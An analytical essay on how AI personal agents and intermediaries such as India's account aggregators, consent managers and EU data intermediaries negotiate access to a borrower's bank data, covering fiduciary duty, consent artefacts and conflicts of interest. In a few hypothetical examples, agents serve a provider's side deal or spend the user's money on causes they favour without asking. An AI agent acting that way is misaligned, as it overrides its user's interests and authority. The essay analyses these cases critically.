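# Intermediary institutions for AI agents that negotiate data access on users' behalf

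## Who acts for whom when access to data is negotiated

When a person or a small business applies for a loan, the lender usually asks to see bank statements. Suppose a shopkeeper wants working capital. The more of her account the lender sees, the better it can judge whether her shop earns enough to repay the loan. She wants decent terms, but would rather not show the lender every payment to a doctor, a landlord or a brother. Her bank has the statements and gains little by passing them to a competitor. Here the bank is the data holder and the lender is the data user.

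Software may now act for either side. The lender can use a firm's agent, an AI system that acts for a company, to request data and decide what to offer for it. The shopkeeper can use a personal agent, an AI system that a user authorises to act for them in dealings with firms. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) imagined an assistant as a "negotiator of user preferences on privacy". In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) describes personal agents as beginning to negotiate for people over refunds, bills, deposits and sales. These negotiations also involve data. In Liu's test scenarios, a refund desk can improve its offer once it sees a valid receipt, and 28% of the situations include documents that the agent may share only with the user's approval.

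Suppose the lender's agent asks for two years of statements from all the shopkeeper's accounts, for "credit and related services", with a fresh copy each day until she repays. Her personal agent might offer six months of statements from the shop's account alone, for this one decision, in a single transfer, if the lender deletes the file within a month and shows it to nobody else. It might add that she would share more for a lower interest rate. These terms cover most of what two agents could bargain over: which data, for what purpose, for how long, how often the lender may access it, who else may see it, and what the user gets in return.

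Sharing less data is not always better for the shopkeeper. NITI Aayog's *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), a draft policy paper from the Indian government's think-tank, estimated that 92% of India's small businesses lacked formal credit even before the pandemic. Lenders mostly wanted collateral, and a record of past turnover could stand in for it. A personal agent that refused every request would protect her privacy but lose her the loan. But a lender with daily access to her records will also see when she is short of cash and in a weak position to renegotiate. Someone has to weigh these things on her behalf, and it matters who that is and what they stand to gain.

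### Principals, agents and fiduciaries

Economists and lawyers call a person who delegates a task the principal and whoever acts for them the agent. The principal-agent problem arises because the agent usually knows more about what it is doing than the principal can check, and may have different interests. Riedl and Desai (2025) give an example in *AI Agents and the Law*. You are willing to pay $10,000 for 100 widgets and leave the buying to an agent. A seller accepts $9,000, but the agent bills you $10,000 and keeps the difference. You have the widgets at the price you agreed to, so you have no reason to suspect anything.

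The law deals with this mainly through fiduciary duty. A fiduciary is someone who undertakes to act for another person in a relationship of trust, as a lawyer does for a client, and must therefore put that person's interests first. A much-cited English statement of the duty comes from a case about a home loan. In 1988 a solicitor acted for a couple buying a house for £73,000 and, as was usual, also for the building society lending them £59,000. The society lent on condition that the couple borrow nothing else for the purchase, but they had arranged for their bank to secure £3,350 of old debt on the new house. The solicitor knew this but overlooked it, and reported that there was no other borrowing. When the couple defaulted, the society tried to recover its whole loss from him, arguing that he had been a disloyal fiduciary.

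The English Court of Appeal, in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), treated the solicitor as careless but not disloyal. Lord Justice Millett wrote that loyalty is the duty that distinguishes a fiduciary, and that "mere incompetence is not enough" to breach it. He also wrote that a fiduciary with two principals needs the informed consent of both if their interests may conflict, and may have to stop acting for at least one of them if the duties owed to them actually conflict. A company that supplied agents to both the lender and the shopkeeper would be in much the same position as the solicitor, whether or not a court would hold it to the same duty.

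A go-between has a conflict of interest when it gains from an outcome that is worse for the user. The conflict can exist before anyone has lost anything. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, uses the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach of her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgment she made with her own profit in mind.

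Standing in the middle does not by itself make anyone a fiduciary, though. Some British car dealers arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders. The UK Supreme Court decided in August 2025 that they owed no fiduciary duty in doing so, as RPC's *The Supreme Court puts the brakes on motor finance claims* (2025) explains. A borrower may easily assume that the helpful person with the forms is on her side. (Indian usage adds a trap of its own. A "data fiduciary" in India's data protection debates is an institution that holds or uses people's data, such as a bank, and the term does not mean that the bank acts for them in a negotiation.)

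### Loyalty, and what people confuse with it

A personal agent is loyal if it acts in the user's interest within the delegated task and does not let its own gain, or that of its provider (the company that builds or runs it), determine what it does. Loyalty is easily confused with competence, obedience and alignment in general, but failures of each call for different remedies.

An agent that misreads a request and sends two years of statements when six months would do fails as the solicitor did. Lange classes this failure under a separate duty of care, which requires competent and informed judgment. Better models should help agents meet that duty, but they do nothing for loyalty, because a more capable agent with a bad incentive will serve that incentive more effectively.

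Liu describes obedience as a duty to take binding steps only within the authority the user has granted, and to ask before going further. An agent can meet that duty and still be disloyal. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425 and, without breaking any instruction, buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with the seller. The opposite case is harder, because a loyal agent may have reason to resist what the user says she wants. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) discusses this through a user who asks for tips on the best vape, and favors an adviser that offers guidance and leaves the choice with the user. If the shopkeeper tells her agent to send whatever the lender asks for, the agent should point out that the lender is asking for more than it needs, and then do as she decides.

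Whether the $450 purchase counts as disloyal depends on how loyalty is measured. Liu's benchmark records a breach when the agent commits the user to terms worse than her current limit. The purchase passes because it is under $500, and the lost $25 would show up only in a separate score for how much of the available gain the agent secured. That seems fair for a test whose only parties are a user, an agent and a counterparty. But the test includes no provider with a side deal, so a good loyalty score is little evidence about conflicts of interest.

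Alignment, the general effort to make AI systems act on human values, may not ensure that an agent acts only for its user. Developers have largely settled on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the values to train for. Riedl and Desai observe that the agent in their example was helpful and did no apparent harm, since the user got the item within budget. They add a case with no side deal, in which an agent shopping for a phonograph finds two sellers with identical ones. It pays the higher price because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent learned in training. Many people would approve of the cause, but the agent has spent the user's money on it without asking her.

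In most of these cases, the conflict of interest lies with the provider. Aguirre and colleagues remark that an AI assistant presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect, so the conflicts that matter are those of the company behind it. That company can easily act on its interests by placing hidden instructions ahead of the user's in the text that the model receives. OpenAI's published specification of February 2025, which Riedl and Desai cite, ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's. Training the agent to behave better does not remove the conflict. Lange points out that the developer still has the same interest, still controls the system, and makes its next decision under the same conflict. According to Aguirre and colleagues, telling users about the conflict does little either, because such notices tend to end up in terms that nobody reads or become so common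 that everyone clicks past them.

### From shared passwords to consent managers

People needed to move data between institutions long before anyone suggested using AI agents to do it. NITI Aayog listed the usual methods in India as notarised printouts, files sent by email, USB stick or browser upload, and screen scraping. In screen scraping, the customer gives a third party her username and password, and the third party's software logs in as her and copies what it finds.

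Sharing a password is a bad way to grant access to bank data because it opens everything behind the login, for any purpose, until the borrower changes it. The bank also may not be able to tell a scraper from the borrower. An uploaded statement reveals less, but it still shows every line, the lender has to check that it hasn't been altered, and the borrower has no practical control over the copy afterwards. Neither method records what the borrower agreed to, except perhaps in a page of blanket terms.

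Regulated intermediaries of somewhat different kinds came in to replace these practices. In the UK and the EU, open banking lets customers have their bank share account data with authorised third parties through a standard software connection. The open-banking provider that asks for the customer's consent is typically also the firm that receives and uses the data. India gave the job of collecting consent to a separate company, the account aggregator, which is licensed by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) and carries the customer's financial data from data holder to data user. In RBI's *Regulatory Framework for Account Aggregators* (2021), the bank's deputy governor said the aggregator may not store the data or use it for any other purpose. *Consent brokers* (Christopher, 2019), written when the first aggregators were still running pilots, describes what they had to let users control: who gets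 the data, which data, for what purpose and for what period, with a right to revoke. These controls cover most of the terms in the shopkeeper's bargain, but not what she gets in return, which she has to settle in the loan contract.

A consent manager extends the idea beyond finance. It is a company, registered under India's data protection law, through which people give, review and withdraw consent to the use of their personal data. Companies have been able to apply for registration since 13 November 2026, when the relevant rule took effect, as Verma reports in *DPDP Dilemma* (2026). They need a net worth of at least 2 crore (20 million) rupees, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), and the Data Protection Board assesses their applications. The Board could not do so at first, as a ministry official said that appointments were still open on 14 November, according to Hindustan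 Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The law's wider duties and penalties begin only on 13 May 2027, as Rijo notes in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026). Consent managers therefore have rules to study but no track record yet, so evidence about how such institutions behave in practice has to come from account aggregators and open banking.

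NITI Aayog set out the reasoning behind India's design in a 2020 paper. The central bank, RBI, had issued its framework for account aggregators in September 2016, and major banks had launched the system among a closed group of users in July 2019. NITI Aayog, working with volunteers from the technology think-tank iSPIRT, then turned the financial scheme into a general architecture that other sectors could adopt. It argued that institutions holding people's data have their own uses for it, so the country needed a new class of institutions whose economic interests were closer to the individual's. These would compete for users, who could switch easily. They would keep the consent artefact, a signed, machine-readable record of each permission, and would be data-blind, meaning that they could pass data on without being able to read it.

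NITI Aayog criticised the British model for having one institution handle both consent and data collection. Its main stated reason was that reaching people across a country as large and varied as India would require specialists who could obtain consent by audio, by video or with a human helper. Separating the two jobs also removes a conflict of interest, since the firm that asks for permission no longer profits from reading the data that passes through it. It is less clear whether the separation gives the intermediary any positive reason to serve the user. NITI Aayog asserted that incentives would align and left the business model to be worked out by experiment, and Christopher found the first aggregators quite unsure how they would make money.

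The paper also expresses the hope that consent managers would look out for people's interests, for instance by finding ways to deal with consent fatigue, in which people tire of requests and approve them without reading. This role is somewhat hard to reconcile with data-blindness, because an account aggregator can see that a lender wants two years of statements but not what is in them. It also has no authority to offer six months instead.

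A personal agent would need both access to the user's data and the authority to negotiate over it. It has to read the statements to know that six months of them will persuade the lender, then guess how much the lender will pay for more and decide when to settle. These decisions take judgment, which is hard to regulate with a list of prohibitions. A regulator can tell an aggregator not to store, read or sell data, and that covers much of what could go wrong because the aggregator decides so little. Riedl and Desai explain the duty of loyalty as a legal response to the problem that a principal cannot write down every wish in advance. Lange argues similarly that the breadth of a developer's discretion calls for open-ended standards instead of specific rules.

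So the lessons of these intermediaries may apply only partly to AI agents. A limited, revocable permission looks useful whoever negotiates, but data-blindness cannot apply in the same form to an agent that has to read the data to do its job. It is unclear which existing safeguards still protect the shopkeeper once her go-between also decides what to give away and what to ask for, and what would have to replace the others.

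## How a permission is written, checked and withdrawn

How well a limited, revocable permission protects the shopkeeper depends on its terms and on who can check that the lender follows them.

The Reserve Bank of India (2025) set out what a consent must contain and who must check it in Directions of 28 November, which replaced its earlier ones. The parties' messages follow a specification from Reserve Bank Information Technology (ReBIT), the central bank's technology company. ReBIT's *NBFC* (2023), named after the "non-banking financial company" licence that aggregators hold, gives an overview of the messages. The network's industry body, Sahamati (2026), adds a code of conduct on operating details, such as what it means to "delete" data.

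### From request to approval

Before a lender can get the shopkeeper's statements this way, she has to register with an aggregator and link her bank accounts to it. The aggregator sends the bank her mobile number and a second identifier, normally her tax number, and the bank returns masked details of any accounts that match. She then proves to the bank that the accounts are hers, for example with a one-time code. The Directions forbid the aggregator to request or store her banking password, which removes the main danger of screen scraping. Sahamati's code bars the aggregator from telling a data user, such as the lender, which accounts it has found.

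The lender then sends the aggregator a consent request stating what it wants and why. The aggregator must show the shopkeeper every term the artefact will contain and tell her that she can complain to the authorities if it fails to resolve a grievance. ReBIT's April 2026 standards for consent screens ban pre-ticked boxes and require clear options to accept and reject, according to Sahamati's *ReBIT's AA Client Standards* (2026).

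She chooses which accounts to include and approves or rejects the request. She can do little else to negotiate within the network, because ReBIT defines messages for requesting a consent, checking its status, fetching data and sending notices, but none for making a counter-offer. If she would rather share six months of statements than fourteen, she has to persuade the lender, outside the network, to send a different request.

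### What the artefact contains

Once she approves, the aggregator generates the consent artefact, signs it digitally and sends it to her bank. The Directions require the artefact to contain:

- the customer's identity, with contact details optional;
- the nature of the information requested;
- the purpose of collecting it;
- the identity of any recipients;
- a web or other address to which a notice must go each time someone uses the artefact to access information;
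- the dates on which the consent was created and expires, and the aggregator's identity and signature.

The central bank can prescribe further fields. Its own list omits how often the lender may collect more data and how long it may keep that data, both of which matter a good deal to a borrower.

ReBIT's format supplies both. Under the Directions, firms supervised by the central bank are expected to adopt it. *RBI AA Swagger* (itsbalamurali, 2019) is a developer's copy of an early version. A request in that version must include a purpose, whether the lender will fetch the data once or repeatedly, the maximum frequency, the dates the data may cover, and the "data life", defined as how long the lender may store the data.

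The same version has a field for a filter, which the bank uses to leave out transactions by type or amount. This might suit the shopkeeper better than any limit on dates. A lender that wants to know her turnover may need only her incoming payments, and then it would never see what she paid the doctor. But Sahamati omits the filter from both its list of an artefact's key attributes and its published example.

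That example, Sahamati's *Consent Artefact*, is for a loan application and uses dates from 2019. Its entries are as follows.

| Field | Entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Start and expiry | 6 to 26 December 2019 | The lender can use the permission for 20 days |
| Consent mode | Store | The lender may keep a copy, not just view the data |
| Fetch type | One-time | The lender may collect the data once |
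| Consent types | Profile, summary, transactions | The holder's details, the account's value and the individual entries |
| Data user | DC1 | The lender's identifier |
| Data holder | DP1 | The bank's identifier |
| Customer | customer_identifier@AA_identifier | The borrower's address at her aggregator |
| Purpose | Code 103, "To process borrower's loan application" | A standard code and a text that the borrower can read |
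| Data range | 1 June to 1 December 2019 | Six months of statements |
| Data life | 15 days | How long the lender may work with the data |
| Frequency | Once a day | No practical effect, since the fetch is one-time |
| Signature | A string of characters | The aggregator's seal on the terms |

These terms are close to what the shopkeeper's agent offered. Her condition that the lender show the file to nobody else needs no field, since the Directions forbid the lender to use or disclose the data except as the artefact specifies. The lower interest rate she wanted has no field either, and no rule covers it. In the UK, the standards body Open Banking has providers tell customers at the point of consent what they will get in return, but that statement describes a service, such as a budgeting app, and doesn't record a negotiated price.

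The purpose field is less precise than it looks because ReBIT has only five purpose codes, and Sahamati concedes that each is broad enough to cover several uses. To compensate, Sahamati's code of conduct forbids a data user to put two purposes into one artefact. A lender needs one consent for deciding whether to lend and another for monitoring the borrower's account afterwards, because these count as separate purposes. It also may not have the borrower sign a broader consent elsewhere in its app that lets it reuse the data to sell her other products. A request for "credit and related services" would break these rules.

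### The bank's checks and the transfer

To collect the statements, the lender sends the aggregator the artefact's ID, the dates it wants and key material for encrypting the session. The aggregator passes this to the bank. The Directions require the bank to verify that the consent is valid, that the request fits the dates and use the consent specifies, and that the aggregator is genuine. The bank checks the digital signature against the terms it received, so if anyone had changed six months to sixty after the shopkeeper approved, the signature would no longer match.

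The bank then signs the statements, encrypts them and sends them to the aggregator, which confirms the lender's identity and forwards the file, which it cannot read. The lender can check the bank's signature to confirm that the borrower has not edited her statements. This is an improvement on an uploaded PDF, and it also helps honest borrowers, because a lender that trusts the figures has less reason to demand other proof.

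But the bank cannot check that the shopkeeper agreed. It verifies the aggregator's credentials and signature and trusts the aggregator to have authenticated her, as Sahamati's *FAQ* explains. The Directions require the aggregator's signature, not hers, so the artefact records only a licensed company's statement that she approved these terms. It would look the same if her nephew had approved them using her phone and passcode. ReBIT's 2026 standards make impersonation harder by requiring two-factor authentication and tying the aggregator's mobile app to a particular device and SIM card, but the bank still relies on the aggregator.

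### Notice and revocation

The bank must log every request and how it responded, and submit the log to the aggregator. The aggregator must let the shopkeeper look up which consents she has given and which firms have received her data. If a lender fetches her data repeatedly, Sahamati's code requires the aggregator to notify her regularly, though each aggregator may decide how. If she complains, the aggregator has a month to deal with the complaint before she can appeal to the central bank.

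The Reserve Bank of India requires aggregators to let customers revoke a consent in whole or in part, after which the bank receives a new artefact. Sahamati adds that no consent can be irrevocable, even if the lender wants it to be. A customer can start the withdrawal in the lender's or the bank's app, which must either send her to the aggregator to finish or explain how to get there. If she closes her account with the aggregator, all her active consents lapse at once.

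All this works because the bank still holds the data and can refuse the next request. Revocation does not affect the statements the lender already has.

### What nobody in the exchange can check

Sahamati's code interprets the data-life field differently from the 2019 schema. A data life of 24 hours means that the lender may use the statements for 24 hours and must then "delete" them. The code defines this as a "soft delete", in which the lender stops using the data but may archive it for as long as other laws require, or to deal with queries and disputes. This is reasonable, since a lender may need to show a court or a regulator why it refused someone. But if the shopkeeper wants her data deleted within a month, an artefact with a data life of one month does not guarantee that. The rule also refers only to raw data, not to any score or profile that the lender has computed from it.

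Neither she, her bank nor the aggregator can see whether the lender respects even this softer limit, because the lender uses the data inside its own systems. Some related safeguards have the same weakness. A lender may collect monitoring data only while a loan is active, but Sahamati (2024) makes the lender responsible for configuring its own systems to ensure this. The aggregator can count how often the lender fetches data, but it can't tell from the artefact whether the lender ever paid out the loan. Every data user must be registered with and regulated by a financial regulator, so an inspector could in principle check. Sahamati itself relies on checklists, reviews when firms join and public dashboards for enforcement, and its code doesn't include penalties.

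The network has partly addressed the other blind spot, which is whether the lender asked for more than it needed. Sahamati publishes templates that cap each term of a request according to its purpose. Since 1 June 2025, aggregators have compared every request with these caps and rejected any that exceed them, according to Sahamati's *Common FAQs on Fair Use Template Library*. The template for a loan application allows one fetch of at most 14 months of data, with one month to collect it and one month to use it. The lender's request for two years of the shopkeeper's statements would fail this check without her having to object. Its demand for a fresh copy each day would also fail, because the cap for monitoring a loan is five fetches a month.

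The caps are much looser than a careful negotiator would want. Industry councils made up mainly of data users proposed them, and a Sahamati committee approved them. Lenders can request 14 months of data because they look for trends over 13 complete months and may ask partway through a month. The same template covers everything from a credit card to a secured loan, and it lists 19 kinds of financial information, including shares, pensions and insurance policies. A lender considering a small working-capital loan could request 14 months of all 19 kinds and still comply with the template.

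Sahamati tells data users to ask for less data where less would do, but an aggregator only checks a request against the cap. The aggregator can hardly do more, because how much data a lender needs depends on how that lender makes its decisions. Of the parties to the exchange, only the lender can find out whether data from months seven to fourteen ever changes its decisions, by rerunning past applications with and without that data.

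### How long permissions last

Consent to use data for a loan decision is short, but consent to monitor the borrower may run for the term of the loan, up to five years. At five fetches a month, the lender could retrieve account data as many as 300 times, though each fetch may add only what is new since the last one, plus a week's overlap. Consent for collecting overdue debts may run for up to eight years, but the lender may use it only when a payment is more than a day late. For loans of under a year, both monitoring and collection consents may continue for three months after the loan was due to end, so a two-month loan can have a five-month consent. Outside lending, Sahamati's *Fair Use Template Library* limits apps that analyse spending and investments to one year and 45 fetches.

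A long consent also covers records that do not exist yet. In Sahamati's example, a customer gives a one-year consent on 17 November 2024 with a 13-month data range. It covers statements from October 2023 to November 2025, and when she agrees she cannot know what the second half will contain.

These limits come from the templates, not the format. The *API Documentation* from Unacores, a software vendor, still lists "INF", presumably infinite, as a possible unit for data life.

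The UK instead required customers to renew their permission. Under rules that took effect in 2019, a customer who had connected an app to a bank account had to authenticate again at the bank at least every 90 days, or the app lost access. Someone with accounts at three banks had to renew three times a quarter for each app. Open Banking's *Customer Experience Guidelines* treat renewal as a separate procedure, alongside dashboards at the provider and at the bank where customers can view and revoke access. Providers complained that many customers dropped out at renewal, and that some noticed access had lapsed only when their budgeting or accounting software stopped updating.

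The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, accepted that the rule was hindering services people wanted. Its policy statement PS21/19 of November 2021 dropped the repeated bank login. Instead, the provider must ask its customers every 90 days whether they still consent, and stop collecting data from those who do not confirm. The change took effect during 2022. The EU, which had the same rule, kept the bank login but later extended the interval to 180 days.

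It is unclear how much of the earlier drop-out was a loss. A permission that lapses by default cuts off people who still want the service but miss the prompt, and it protects people who had forgotten that a firm could see their account. A count of lapsed connections includes both groups, and the providers who complained had an obvious interest in attributing the lapses to the first. The new rule is more convenient, but the provider, whose business depends on users renewing, now asks them to renew instead of the bank, which had little to gain if they did. India's monitoring template has no renewal step and relies on notices and the borrower's right to revoke.

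### What the record can show about an AI agent

Suppose the shopkeeper's personal agent negotiates the terms and the network then carries them out. The network would need some way to confirm that the agent has her authority. The signed consent artefact would limit the damage from a bad agent. If the lender's agent persuaded hers to hand over two years of statements, the aggregator would reject the request, and the bank would release only what the signed terms covered. She could revoke an ongoing consent, and the logs would record which data went to whom and when. These safeguards do not depend on the agent being honest or clever, which is a considerable advantage when its owner cannot easily inspect its reasoning.

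Renewal might work better with an agent, because few people will review a list of old permissions every 90 days, but software could do it easily. However, an agent that confirmed every prompt without reviewing the permission would defeat the purpose, and its confirmations would look the same in the record as considered ones.

The same problem applies to the bargain itself. One agent might give the lender 14 months of statements at the first request, while another gets the same loan at the same rate for only six months' worth. Both artefacts would be valid, within the caps and correctly signed. If the first agent's provider took a commission from the lender, no field would record it. To tell the two agents apart, someone would need to see the offers each made and rejected, and know the least the lender would have accepted. A test such as Liu's can score how much of the available gain an agent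 secured because the test's designer can set the other side's limit in advance. In a real negotiation, only the lender knows its limit, and it has good reason not to reveal it.

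## What an intermediary may see, do and own

The shopkeeper's intermediary may have a reason to favour the lender, and even a perfect record of her consent would not show it. Regulators have tried to remove such reasons by restricting how an intermediary may use its position between her and the lender. If it never keeps her statements, it cannot sell them, and if it has no loans of its own, it has less reason to push her towards one.

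The Reserve Bank of India wrote restrictions of this kind into its Directions for account aggregators. India's rules for consent managers rely more on a general duty to the user, and the EU relies mainly on separating the intermediary from its owner's other services.

### What account aggregators may not do

Under the Directions, an aggregator may not keep any of the financial information it fetches, and that information is not its property. It therefore cannot build a file on the shopkeeper and sell it, or use it to score her or make it hard for her to leave.

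The Directions do not require that the aggregator be unable to read the data passing through its systems. Their definition of the business even includes "consolidating, organizing and presenting" the information, which is hard to do with an encrypted file. The aggregator's inability to read the data comes from ReBIT's technical specification, which the Directions only "expect" supervised firms to adopt.

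The aggregator also knows a lot about the shopkeeper without opening any statement. Its record of her consents shows that she approached four lenders in March and was still looking in April. Other lenders would pay for a list of such people. The Directions forbid the aggregator to use customer information for anything but the service the customer asked for, or to pass it on without her explicit consent. But the aggregator holds this information itself, and it takes an inspection to discover misuse.

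The ban on holding banking passwords keeps the aggregator from collecting data without a consent artefact. But the bank relies on the aggregator's signature, so an aggregator willing to forge a consent would not need the user's password. The main check against forgery is an outside auditor, who must examine the aggregator's systems at least once every two years and whose report goes to the central bank.

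An aggregator also may not support transactions, so the shopkeeper cannot take out the loan or pay an instalment through it. A broker who earns a commission when a deal closes gains as much from a bad deal as from a good one, as the British car dealers did. The rule keeps the aggregator out of that position, but an aggregator paid for each consent or transfer still earns money only if the shopkeeper accepts.

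The rule against any other business goes further. An aggregator may only aggregate accounts, though it may invest spare cash as long as it does not trade. It cannot lend, sell credit scores or run advertisements. If it could lend, it could show the shopkeeper its own loan offer just as she was approving another lender's request, and ask her to share the same statements with its lending department. The rule prevents this within the company that holds the licence, but a parent or sister company may still lend.

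The aggregator also may not use a third party to carry out its business. The obvious contractor would be a technology vendor that also builds lenders' systems, and the shopkeeper's aggregator would then depend on a firm whose larger customers are the lenders she is dealing with. The ban's scope is unclear, because the Directions also require aggregators to review their existing outsourcing and bring it into line with the general rules for finance companies. The central bank evidently expects some outsourcing, but it doesn't explicitly distinguish the core service from the support that an aggregator may buy in.

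The last limit is on who may control an aggregator. The central bank must approve in advance any takeover, any share purchase that would let the buyer nominate a director, and certain changes in shareholding and management. Before it registers an aggregator, it must also be satisfied that the company's promoters are "fit and proper", which allows it to keep out dishonest or incompetent people. But a well-run bank would presumably pass this test, and its interests as an owner may differ from the shopkeeper's.

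### Owners with an interest in the data

The Directions do not forbid lenders, payment companies or software vendors from owning an aggregator, and some aggregators have owners or affiliates of these kinds. NESL Asset Data belongs to National E-Governance Services, whose shareholders include State Bank of India and other banks. Perfios, which sells lenders software for analysing bank statements, has an aggregator in its group. CAMSfinserv belongs to Computer Age Management Services, which keeps investor records for mutual funds, and the payments company PhonePe launched its own aggregator in 2023.

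These ties do not break the rules, and they are not evidence that any customers were harmed by them. Ownership by banks may even have helped at the start, when an aggregator was useless until banks connected to it. But a parent company could still gain quite a lot from an aggregator that followed every limit above. The aggregator does not store or read the data, but it designs the app and decides how much to explain, how often to remind the shopkeeper of a request she has ignored, and whose technical problems to fix first. An aggregator owned by a lender would have some reason to make sharing easy and to serve the lender's rivals slowly.

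ReBIT's standards for consent screens limit this somewhat, but a systems audit would probably miss the rest. Finding it would require comparing how often customers approve similar requests on different aggregators, and how quickly each aggregator serves lenders inside and outside its owner's group. The central bank could ask for these figures, since it may inspect any aggregator at any time and require any returns it sees fit.

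The central bank can also cancel an aggregator's registration for breaking any Direction. This threat works best against clear violations, because an inspector can establish fairly objectively whether a company stores statements, holds passwords or runs a lending business. It is much harder to show that a company designed its app with its owner's profits in mind, and closing a company over a badly worded reminder would be drastic. The central bank can exempt any company from any of the limits to avoid hardship or for another "just and sufficient reason".

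### A duty to the user for consent managers

Section 6(8) of India's data protection act makes a consent manager accountable to the individual and requires it to act on her behalf. ELP's *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026), a law firm's note, calls this a "fiduciary-like duty". The First Schedule to the *DPDP Rules 2025*, which sets out the detailed conditions, goes further and requires the consent manager to "act in a fiduciary capacity" towards her. Rijo contrasts this duty to the individual with the consent tools that European publishers install under the EU's privacy law. Those tools collect choices on behalf of the website.

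The Schedule does not define "fiduciary capacity". At a minimum, on the reasoning in *Mothew*, the consent manager may not let its own interests or those of a lender affect how it serves the shopkeeper. It is less clear whether it must volunteer useful information. Suppose a lender asks for two years of statements and the consent manager knows, from thousands of similar requests, that most lenders accept six months. A solicitor acting for the shopkeeper would surely tell her. A consent manager might answer that it undertook only to present requests and carry out her decisions, not to comment on the requests. A dispute will probably settle the question, but not for some years.

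The Schedule is more definite about data-blindness. A consent manager must arrange the sharing of data so that it cannot read the contents, which turns a feature of the aggregators' technical specification into a legal obligation. It must also keep a record, for at least seven years, of every consent the user gave, denied or withdrew, the notices she saw and the data that was shared. She can ask for this record in machine-readable form, and a personal agent could learn from it what she usually refuses. But a list of everything she declined to share, and with whom, may also reveal what she has to hide. Only the fiduciary duty protects her from a consent manager that studies this list, since data-blindness does not cover it.

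On conflicts of interest, the Schedule covers ground that the Directions for aggregators do not. The consent manager must:

- avoid conflicts of interest with data fiduciaries, including their promoters and key managers;
- have measures to ensure that no conflict arises from its own directors' and senior managers' jobs, directorships, shareholdings or significant money dealings with such firms;
- publish the name of everyone who owns more than 2% of its shares, and of every company in which its own promoters, directors or senior managers hold more than 2%;
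- obtain the Data Protection Board's approval before control of the company changes hands.

The company must write the first two obligations into its own constitution and needs the Board's approval to amend those clauses, so new owners can't drop them on their own.

The Schedule bans conflicts of interest rather than all financial interests in data fiduciaries, and leaves the Board to decide which interests create a conflict. Nearly every company with customers uses personal data and so is a data fiduciary. If the Schedule banned all financial interests in such companies, hardly anyone with business experience could serve as a director. A consent manager that was 30% owned by a bank would have to name the bank on its website. It is unclear whether the bank would also have to sell its shares, but if the consent manager asked users to share data with the bank, it would find it hard to argue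 that there was no conflict.

In other respects, consent managers have more freedom than aggregators. The Schedule does not confine them to one business or forbid them to support transactions. But it forbids them to subcontract any of their obligations. According to DPDP Wiki's *First Schedule*, a compliance company's commentary, this means they cannot outsource consent tracking to a technology vendor.

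### Registration opens before the regulator is ready

The ministry said its financial and technical conditions, including a minimum net worth of 2 crore rupees, ensure that consent managers have the resources to provide a secure and reliable service, IANS reported. One objection, published on the legal commentary site Legal Service India, is that the threshold is steep and was introduced without any discussion of structural independence.

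The second half of that complaint goes too far, given the conflict rules in the same Schedule. The sum is not unusual either, since aggregators need the same amount in net owned funds. But a minimum net worth does nothing to make an intermediary independent and may slightly reduce independence. A subsidiary of a large bank or telecoms company can easily raise 2 crore rupees, while a small company with no such parent may struggle.

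Nobody yet knows how strictly the Board will apply these rules. According to Rijo, its power to inquire into breaches of the registration conditions took effect when registration opened on 13 November 2026, but the Board's seats were still unfilled. People cannot act through a consent manager until May 2027. Constitutional challenges to the framework are also pending before India's Supreme Court, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, so a founder has to commit money before knowing whether the law will stay in its present form.

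### Two licences for much the same job

AZB & Partners' *Consent Managers under India's DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026) explains that the consent manager grew out of the account aggregator. The two jobs are still hard to tell apart. In the Schedule's example of a consent manager's work, a bank wants to see a statement that a customer holds at another bank. She uses the platform to give her consent and to instruct her own bank, which then sends the statement. The shopkeeper's aggregator does almost the same thing. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) compares the arrangement to two guards at two entrances to one vault, hired under different standards. The danger is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company chooses the more lenient regulator for the same work.

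The central bank's Directions require a company to hold the bank's certificate before it can operate as an account aggregator. The only exception is for firms that another financial regulator supervises and that aggregate only the kind of account that regulator oversees. The Data Protection Board is not on the list of financial regulators, so registering with it does not exempt a company.

A consent manager might still be able to avoid this restriction. The Directions define an aggregator's business as "retrieving or collecting" financial information and presenting it to the customer or a data user. In the Schedule's illustration, the first bank sends the statement to the second, and the platform carries only the consent and the instruction. A company that worked this way could argue that it never retrieves anything. If that argument succeeded, the company could do the most delicate part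 of an aggregator's work, obtaining the customer's consent, while also running other businesses.

Conversely, an aggregator that wanted to manage consents for health records as well as bank accounts would need either an exemption from the ban on other business or a sister company. It might also have to register with the Board for the work it already does, because the data protection act requires every consent manager to register, and the central bank's Directions apply in addition to other laws.

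The shopkeeper's choice of app would determine what the intermediary owes her, though she is unlikely to know this when she chooses. A consent manager would be her fiduciary. Under the Directions, an aggregator must have a "Citizen's Charter" that guarantees her rights and must obey a list of prohibitions, but it does not have to put her interests first.

### The European version

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates data intermediation services. In any sector, these services connect people or companies that have data with others that want to use it. They can charge for this, but according to the European Commission's public register, they may not use the data for their own profit, for instance by selling it or building a product on it.

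Two of the Act's conditions deal with conflicts that India's central bank handles differently or not at all. An intermediary may use the data and metadata it acquires only to improve its own service, so it cannot sell a list of people who are looking for loans. Its prices and other terms also may not depend on whether a customer uses its other services. Without this condition, a bank that ran an intermediary could use it to win customers, for example by offering the shopkeeper better terms for sharing her data if she moved her current account there. The Act also requires an intermediary that serves individuals to act in their best interest when it helps them exercise their rights and, where appropriate, to advise them on what a data user intends before they consent.

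The best-known condition is that an intermediary must be a legal entity separate from its owner's other businesses. This resembles India's single-business rule and has the same gap, because a separate company can still have a parent with interests of its own. For example, the register includes Linxo, a French company that shows people all their accounts in one place. The bank Crédit Agricole bought a majority of Linxo's group in 2020.

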